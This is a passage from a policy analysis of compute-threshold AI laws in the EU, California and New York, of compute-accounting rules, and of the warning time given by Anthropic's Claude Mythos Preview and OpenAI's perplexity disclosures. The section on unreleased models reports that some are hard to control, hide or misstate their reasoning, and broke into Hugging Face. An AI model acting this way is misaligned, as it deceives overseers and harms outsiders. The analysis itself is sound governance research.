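Nvidia's shares partly rebounded after their fall and its sales grew, which suggests that investors had misread V3's narrow cost figure rather than learned something true about the demand for chips. A real drop in demand should have weakened sales, while the effect of a misreading should have faded as analysts explained what the figure left out. But shares also rebound for other reasons, and sales might have grown even faster without DeepSeek. Analysts' notes from January 2025 would be better evidence, since they would show which costs people believed they were comparing. A researcher could also give some investors V3's cost alone and others the same figure with Meta's GPU-hours and OpenAI's research budget, then ask each group to forecast the demand for chips.

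## Laws that depend on training compute

DeepSeek chose which costs to include in its $5.6 million figure. Lawmakers can't let developers choose what to count when legal duties depend on the total. The European Union, California and New York all use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. None of them requires developers to publish their training compute, so their laws are a practical test of how far confidential reports can replace public disclosure.

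### The European rule, step by step

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

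The total must generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Besides the main training run, developers must count reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning and the generation of any private synthetic data (training material written by AI models).

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins, so it can learn of a model before it has been trained. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

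The developer may argue that its model is an exception because it falls short of the most advanced models. It must support this with test results or forecasts, and the European Commission strongly advises it to include the model's architecture, number of parameters, amount of training data and training techniques. A company seeking an exception therefore has good reason to give the Commission many of the details it withholds from the public. It can't use its safeguards as an argument, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the request.

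The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. This power is meant for models like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 still matched models newer than the original GPT-4, which was itself above the threshold according to Epoch AI.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the Commission sent on 29 August. One set, whose recipients the Commission did not name, concerned security, external testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies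 that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about compute.

The public sees much less. The AI Act requires model providers to publish a summary of their training data, but not how much compute they used. *Article 52* of the Act, which the European Commission has posted online, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began.

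### How the American laws compare

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What developers report | Who receives it | What stays private |
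|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Estimated compute and method; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | The compute figure; trade secrets |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Current and planned training, security of the weights, safety-test results | Department of Commerce | The order required no public version |
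| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public; incidents and internal risks go to the Office of Emergency Services | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework, reports on models, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; incidents go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Redactions on similar grounds |

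California's law makes more safety information public than the European one does, but no more information about compute. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The report does not have to disclose compute. Readers can infer only that a developer who publishes one probably believes its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless the company publishes such reports for all its models.

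Biden's order was the most useful of the four for anticipating training runs, at least for the government. It required reports on planned training and on any computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials could have compared the reported clusters with the reported training runs and asked the owner of any cluster without a matching run how it was being used.

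### A model on both sides of the line

Suppose outside researchers estimate that a new model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the true figure could be three times higher or lower, the margin Epoch AI uses for its best estimates. The range then runs from 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25, which includes the European threshold of 10^25. If that range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and errors in either direction are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model is over the threshold is about 61%. A regulator could reasonably write to the developer on that basis, but would hardly have grounds to fine it.

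If an outside estimate could be off by a factor of three, it can show which side of the 10^25 threshold a model is on only if it is above 3 × 10^25 or below about 3.3 × 10^24. If it could be off by a factor of ten, it has to be above 10^26 or below 10^24. Many of the models worth checking lie between those limits.

The developer is also uncertain, but less so than outsiders. If it estimates 1.2 × 10^25, the permitted error of 30% gives a range from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, which again includes both sides of the 10^25 threshold. It must still notify, because the duty follows from the estimate itself. A developer whose honest estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 need not notify, even if the true total turns out to be 1.2 × 10^25, provided it keeps monitoring and notifies once it learns that it has crossed the threshold. The permitted error leaves doubt about which side the true total is on only when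 the developer's estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, a much narrower band than outsiders face.

If a developer published the number of active parameters and training tokens, outsiders could calculate the pre-training compute almost as accurately as the developer can. They would still need to agree on what other compute to count.

### What belongs in the total

The same training run can total 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual six operations per parameter per token to eight, which increases the total by a third without making the model more capable.

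The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends leaving such recomputation out of the count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting all the computation a project uses, because developers will otherwise move work into whatever the rules exempt. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the Forum's members would have to comply with the rules, and Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation and funds Casper and Bailey. The European guidelines fall between the two proposals.

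| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded versions of a model | No | No, if only people learned from them | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not addressed | Yes, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not addressed | No | Yes |
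| Training a separate reward model | Not addressed | No | Yes |
| Tests done only for safety | Not addressed | No | No |
| Permitted imprecision | Approximations that change the total by under 5% | 30% | Reasonable estimates, with an explanation |

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. The European Commission says that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the training total. Suppose the samples are equally long and the model that writes them is the same size as the model that learns from them. For every token the developer keeps, training takes six operations per parameter and generation takes 20, because the model wrote ten tokens at two operations each. A rule that ignored generation would leave out 77% of the compute. In practice the share is usually smaller, because most training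 data isn't synthetic. Epoch AI puts it at about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it considers an extreme case.

Secrecy makes this part of the rule harder to follow. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's closed model doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't calculate the compute used to generate the data. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the compute from context and the market price of computing power.

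The European approach to synthetic data also leaves a gap. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can obtain, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer could therefore generate data, publish it and leave that compute out of its total. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

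Distillation raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability for little extra compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Under the European guidelines, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. If a company trains a very large teacher, keeps it in-house and sells only a student below 10^25 FLOP, it may not have to notify the Commission of either model. The Commission could still designate the student, but it would first have to find out how capable the student was.

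Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of misleading accounts. V3 learned partly from a model in the R1 series, and DeepSeek left that model's cost out of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. The example is now weaker, because DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000. Including a similar model's cost would have raised the figure by only about 5%. DeepSeek also left out the experiments that preceded V3, which is a much larger omission.

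Whether those experiments should count depends on what the threshold is supposed to measure. The Forum argues that a discarded version contributes nothing directly to the final model, which is a good reason to exclude it if compute stands for the model's capability. If compute stands for the developer's resources, and so for what it might build next, the experiments belong in the total. Counting them would raise the total considerably. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for between 10% and 23% of research spending on compute at three companies. If V3's run was a similar share of the computation behind it, the whole project took between about 1.4 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. This probably overstates the total, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, a legislature that counted experiments but kept the threshold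 at 10^25 would in effect lower it severalfold.

Casper and colleagues also propose that developers file an itemised account of training compute that auditors can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. This may do more good than any particular counting rule, because a regulator can use the items to recalculate the total under a different rule. A regulator can't do that with only a total rounded to two significant figures, although the Commission can ask for more information.

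### Finding the developers a law covers

To apply extra duties, a regulator needs to know which developer has exceeded the compute threshold and with which model. A truthful confidential notice is enough for that. Publishing the compute figure would add nothing for companies such as OpenAI and Google, because nobody doubts that they have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The hard cases are smaller and newer developers. In its June 2025 count, Epoch AI could not tell whether 22 models were above the threshold, and an official could write to all their developers in a day. Outside estimates are therefore good enough to identify which companies to ask, even though they are too imprecise to show whether those companies' models are above the threshold.

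### Detecting a false or missing report

A confidential system works only if developers submit reports and those reports are true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders in which The Future Society and two other campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict enforcement, but the complaint is consistent with the guidelines, which let developers choose their method and rely on their best judgement.

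Outside estimates would catch only gross falsehoods. Suppose a developer uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and sends no notice. Even if outsiders' central estimate is exactly right, a margin of error of a factor of three puts the low end of their range at 8.3 × 10^24, so they can't rule out that the developer stayed below the notification threshold. They could contradict a false report with any confidence only if the developer had understated its compute by more than a factor of three.

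Company records are a better check, though accounts alone may not be enough. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days, and costs $14 million at $2 an hour. That sum would stand out in a small company's accounts. But it would have been only about 0.3% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and an auditor could easily overlook it. However, the companies best able to hide such a run are already known to be covered.

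Regulators can look into a model even if the public doesn't know its compute figure, partly because people inside the company know what it trained. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission can interview company staff, has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and is adding 38 people to its AI Office. Companies building products on a general-purpose model can also report its developer, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

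The Commission's unpublished list is the clearest example of information the public needs to detect missing notices. A researcher or competitor who suspects that a model is over the compute threshold can't report a missing notice without knowing which notices exist. Publishing the names of the notified models would be enough. It would reveal very little to rivals, since a listing would show only that a model is probably above 10^25 FLOP or that the Commission considers it equally capable.

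A published list of models above the compute threshold wouldn't show outsiders whether a developer had reported the right number. In Europe that matters less than it might seem, because duties don't increase with compute above the threshold. A developer would benefit from a false figure only if it put the model below the threshold, and outsiders could challenge that too if they saw that the model was missing from the list.

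### When the better model used less compute

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute helps predict how dangerous a model is. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months before GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could gain more by expanding reinforcement learning and other later stages of training on a smaller model than by pre-training another very large one. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so Epoch's conclusion rests on two uncertain estimates. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

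Both models were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the European presumption would have covered both. But if a threshold fell between their compute totals, the law would cover the weaker model and not the stronger one.

Training for reasoning has weakened the link between training compute and how good a model is, according to an article by Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind, whose own models are subject to these laws. When EU legislators drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% in its strongest setting, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, Epoch thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering,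 which doesn't add to training compute.

So the dispute about reinforcement learning is more about how much weight to give it than whether to count it. All three sets of counting rules weight every operation equally. In 2024, an operation used for reasoning training added far more capability than one used for pre-training, but nobody has a reliable conversion rate between them, and the rate will change as developers use up the easy gains. Writing a rate into law would probably be a mistake.

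Epoch and its co-authors still think training compute is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, because developers allocate it before training and auditors can check it afterwards. GPT-5 is only weak evidence against that more modest claim. DeepSeek-V3 is a better counterexample, since it was close to the frontier but fell below the compute threshold.

### Triggers based on capability or revenue

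The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capability once the methods are mature, and uses compute as a stopgap. A capability test would have caught V3, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a teacher model's compute counts. A developer could also keep its training details secret, as long as an evaluator can test the model.

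The drawback of capability testing is that officials can test a model only after it has been trained, whereas a compute threshold can require developers to notify them before the run starts. Results also depend on how much effort the tester makes. Epoch AI points out that tools such as web search and coding software raise a model's performance without further training, so a model could pass a capability threshold months after its release. A law could use compute for early notice and capability for the final classification. The EU Act already has the elements of this approach in its presumption at 10^25 FLOP and the Commission's power to designate models below that threshold.

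Accountants already audit revenue, and a company can't lower it by redefining a training run. California and New York use it to exempt small companies from the strictest requirements. Revenue alone would be a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with rich backers can train a frontier model before it sells anything. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. A trigger based on total research spending would cover such laboratories and also count the failed experiments that most compute rules leave out.

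Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger duties. Generating data by machine takes a lot of computation but little money, while paying people to write it takes money but no computation, so a developer that avoids one threshold may hit the other. Having both figures also helps guard against fraud. Developers currently keep the cost private too, but again only the regulator would need to see it.

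### Revising the threshold and debating it

The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, but in California the legislature would have to act, on annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. Regulators revising a threshold need to know how many models fall near each threshold they are considering and how capable those models are. The Commission should be able to get this information confidentially, since it receives notices from developers of models above 10^25 FLOP and can ask for the technical documentation of general-purpose models below it. Its scientific service, the JRC (2025), has also coordinated outside experts who wrote reports on the subject, including one on compute thresholds.

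A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, urged the European Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP before the rules began to apply in August 2025, arguing that 10^25 would cover models less capable than legislators had intended. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. In May, the Commission's guidance page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

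The Commission has been slower to develop the alternative. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items set aside. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will change the threshold before it has better defined the systemic risk the threshold is meant to detect.

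Citizens, academics and members of parliament can't properly judge a proposal to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP if the relevant reports are confidential. They would want to know which models would no longer be covered, and whether any of those had shown dangerous abilities. At present they have to rely on outside estimates, which are less reliable around 10^26 than around 10^25 because the developers with the largest runs disclose the least. If estimates can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could actually be below 10^25 or above 10^26.

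This uncertainty helps whoever has the real figures. A company can tell the Commission in private that the threshold covers harmless models, and outsiders can't check whether its examples are typical. The public could follow the argument without exact numbers. A table of the number of notified models in each broad band of compute, with the range of their test scores, would show how many models a higher threshold would exempt and roughly how capable they are. The Commission could compile it from the notices and documentation it is entitled to receive, without naming any developers.

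## Claude Mythos Preview and unreleased models: secrecy and warning time

Banks and hospitals could know exactly how much compute was used to train a model and still have to guess what it could do to their computers. They need warning time, the interval between when a developer learns of a capability and when the public has to deal with it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, is a useful case because Anthropic kept the model's training details private but told some people early what it could do.

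### What Anthropic knew and whom it told

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

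Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document on the model's abilities and risks, covers its training in a few general paragraphs. The data were a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data, then trained the model further to behave according to the company's written principles. These paragraphs omit the amount of compute, the model's size, the cost and any dates. Anthropic disclosed more about what happened after training, though it left out several dates.

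| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Training begins and ends | Unknown |
| Anthropic sees early signs of very strong general capabilities | Unknown, during training |
| Staff begin using an early version, after a 24-hour safety review | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic recognises the leap in cyber abilities | Unknown |
| Discussions with US officials begin | Unknown, but under way by 7 April |
| Selected organisations begin using the model for defence | Unknown, but several weeks before 7 April |
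| Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card | 7 April 2026 |
| Anthropic invites security professionals to apply for access to its strongest models | 6 October 2026 |

Some outside organisations, including Epoch AI and METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested the model before its release to partners. Anthropic also gave it to government organisations to test for cyber and other risks. In one outside assessment, an early version rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. The assessors estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Britain's AISI considered the model's advance in cyber tasks among the largest it had seen.

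Six weeks passed between Mythos Preview's first internal use, on 24 February, and its announcement on 7 April. The true warning time could be longer or shorter. Anthropic may have recognised the model's cyber abilities before or after 24 February, and most people won't have to deal with them until attackers obtain a similar model. At the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models, a similar model would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.2's shorter lag would bring that forward to between August and November 2026. Past lags are only a rough guide to the next one, but defenders could have used them to plan from 7 April.

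### What training details would have added

If Anthropic had published the expected compute and dates before training began, and the compute was well above that of earlier models, outsiders would have expected a stronger model and known roughly when it would arrive. That warning would have helped governments prepare by reserving staff and computers for testing.

But the compute figure would not have pointed to software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had all the training details, and by its own account it discovered the leap in cyber abilities through testing. During training, it noticed that the model would probably be very capable in general. An outsider with only the compute and the dates could hardly have predicted more than that.

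Outsiders who forecast from compute alone might even have underestimated the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and calls the details of the advance "research-sensitive". It admits that this attribution is the part of its evidence it can least substantiate in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. If a new method produced much of the improvement, a description of it would have been more useful to forecasters than the compute figure, but would also have helped rivals build a similar model.

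Disclosing the training compute would have been more informative after April, when the question was who would match Mythos Preview next. If the model's abilities came mostly from a larger training run, any company with enough chips could repeat the result, and outsiders could list those companies. If they came mostly from a method, chip counts would be much less useful for judging who was close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in cyber tasks the same month, which suggests that Anthropic's method was not the only way to achieve it.

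### One score for many abilities

Forecasters often summarise progress with a single number, such as a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a technique from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its usual form, the technique assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

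where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Each model gets only one value of C, so if it does unusually well in one field, the calculation treats most of the excess as noise.

A simplified example shows how much this can hide. Suppose 38 of an index's 40 benchmarks imply that a new model has a capability of 155, and the two cyber benchmarks imply 175. With equal weights, the model scores 156, so the 20-point leap in cyber abilities raises the index by only one point. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, one point is about three weeks of ordinary progress.

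The index is better at showing broad changes. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's measure of task length shows a similar acceleration later that year. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the spread of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Mythos Preview also seems to have been a broad advance. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which is based mostly on internal benchmarks, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the turning point. But the error bars were large, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster rate would last.

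Defenders could not have worked out which field to worry about from even a precise figure for total training compute. The model that broke into operating systems did worse than Opus 4.6 at evading the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic also judged it too weak in open-ended scientific reasoning to give much help in developing novel biological weapons. All these abilities came from the same training run, so its total compute could not explain why one had improved sharply and another had declined.

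### The losses OpenAI published

In November 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders a training detail that is closer to capability than compute is. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well successive models predict text after pre-training. He used log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. At each token, the calculation takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

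log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of these probabilities)

A perfect predictor would score zero. The table lists the values from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and the typical probability each implies if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
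| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

A small improvement in prediction gave OpenAI's models an ability they had lacked. Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

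OpenAI's researchers had the compute, the data and the loss curve, but they could not say which abilities were coming. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. If insiders were surprised, outsiders with the same figures probably would have been too, so secrecy may deserve less blame when forecasters underestimate progress.

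Secrecy did delay outsiders' knowledge of general progress. Mowshowitz takes the figures to suggest that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pre-training then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and has improved further in an unreleased model. OpenAI credits this acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Anyone who had seen the figures as OpenAI recorded them would have known during 2026 that pre-training was now a source of progress alongside reinforcement learning, but everyone else found out in November.

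The measure has serious weaknesses. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that it leaves out advances after pre-training, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, so progress could appear to slow near that limit while models kept getting much better. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

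Comparing different companies' models is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second seems to have passed the level at which OpenAI's models became dangerous at hacking. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

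Companies usually guard pretraining metrics as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which found no equivalent disclosure from OpenAI's rivals. Pachocki conceded that publishing the metrics gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they have better ways to monitor their models. If the scores stayed private, outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping the agreement.

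### Models that outsiders cannot test

Two days after Pachocki's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They described models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

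Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and "far more powerful" is vague without test scores. But some of the evidence is public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied having such models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

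That warning is justified, because unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A rule that requires disclosure only when a model goes on sale would have given Hugging Face no warning.

If companies reserved their best models for internal use, public measures of progress would become misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the estimates of China's lag cover only models that outsiders can test, so they could level off while the models inside the companies kept improving. Training compute and loss would then be among the few remaining signs of what the companies had built, and withholding those figures would harm forecasts more than it did when developers released their best models within months. Reporting duties such as California's rules on internal use would inform officials but not the public.

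### Counting chips instead

Forecasters who can't see training runs estimate how many chips each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the computing power of five companies at the end of 2025 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
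| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Its total rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also perform more computation per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold over those two years.

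Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) bases its estimates for the other companies on spending, power capacity, news reports and studies of individual data centres. Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, then uses a computer to draw from those ranges many times and calculate the number of chips each time. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that setting the ranges involves some guesswork. Chip numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially difficult to estimate because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, and Google rents many of its chips to other firms.

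A bigger problem in estimating the size of a particular training run is that nobody outside the company knows what share of its chips the run used. With 1.19 million H100s at 40% utilisation, Anthropic could perform about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If a training run used between 5% and 50% of that capacity, it took between 1.9 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips widens the range to between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^27. The estimate could therefore vary by a factor of 20, with a factor of ten coming from the unknown share and a factor of two from the chip count. The 5% and 50% are assumptions, but any realistic range would be wide because these companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers.

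Chip counts are still useful for long-term forecasts because they set an upper limit on the size of a training run and show how fast that limit is rising. But they can't show that a developer has begun a run, or that a model has just learned to break into operating systems.

### Notice before and during training

One remedy is for developers to announce large runs in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, what they could not safely publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes what a company could disclose before a frontier run. It could say when it expects to start and finish, how much compute it will use, what the data contain, and how capable and risky it expects the model to be. It could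 also describe the computing cluster and its security, name the people who will test the model, and state how many weeks they will have.

Several such figures are more useful than one because a reader can check them against each other. Researchers know roughly how capable a model should be for a given amount of compute and data, so if a company plans an enormous run but forecasts a modest model, officials should ask why. After the release, officials can also check whether the outside testers got the time they were promised.

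Belfield recognises that training can produce surprises and so wants companies to explain how they will watch for them. Mythos Preview shows why this matters, since a forecast made before training would probably have covered its general strength but not its cyber abilities. Anthropic could have sent officials a second notice when it saw the early signs during training, and a third after the first cyber tests. It may have done something similar in private talks with the US government, but the dates of those talks are unknown.

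The AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball make a broader, democratic argument for disclosure. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that they call transparency "the key to making AI go well" because a society can't deliberate about regulation if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Kokotajlo thanked it and observed that Anthropic had shared less.

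Transformer finds that experts who favour transparency mostly ask for test results and forecasts of capabilities, companies' projections of future risks and plans to limit them, and whistleblower protection. A company could provide all of this without revealing its architecture, data or algorithms. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that the public should learn of new capabilities sooner after the company notices them. Whistleblower protection has become more pressing since he said this, because much of what the public knows about the companies' internal models comes from employees who would only speak anonymously.

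### Whom to warn first

The main objection to early public notice is that attackers and rivals hear it too. If Anthropic had announced in February that a model could find flaws in every major operating system, criminals would have learned that such flaws existed weeks before anyone had fixed them, and rivals would have learned which ability to aim for. Belfield notes that companies also worry that competitors will change their plans to beat an announced date, and that publishing a cluster's location could invite a cyberattack. He replies that large clusters are becoming hard to hide anyway, since satellite images can show their power plants, and that companies can give sensitive details to governments alone.

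Whether early notice helps depends on how much it speeds up the attackers:

time gained by defenders = weeks of earlier notice − weeks by which the notice brings attacks forward

If Anthropic knew of the cyber abilities on 24 February, announcing them that day would have given the public six more weeks of warning. The announcement would have been harmful, though, if it brought comparable attacks forward by more than six weeks. Announcing only the expected compute would have carried much less of this risk because attackers would not have learned what to look for, but it would not have helped defenders work out what to fix either.

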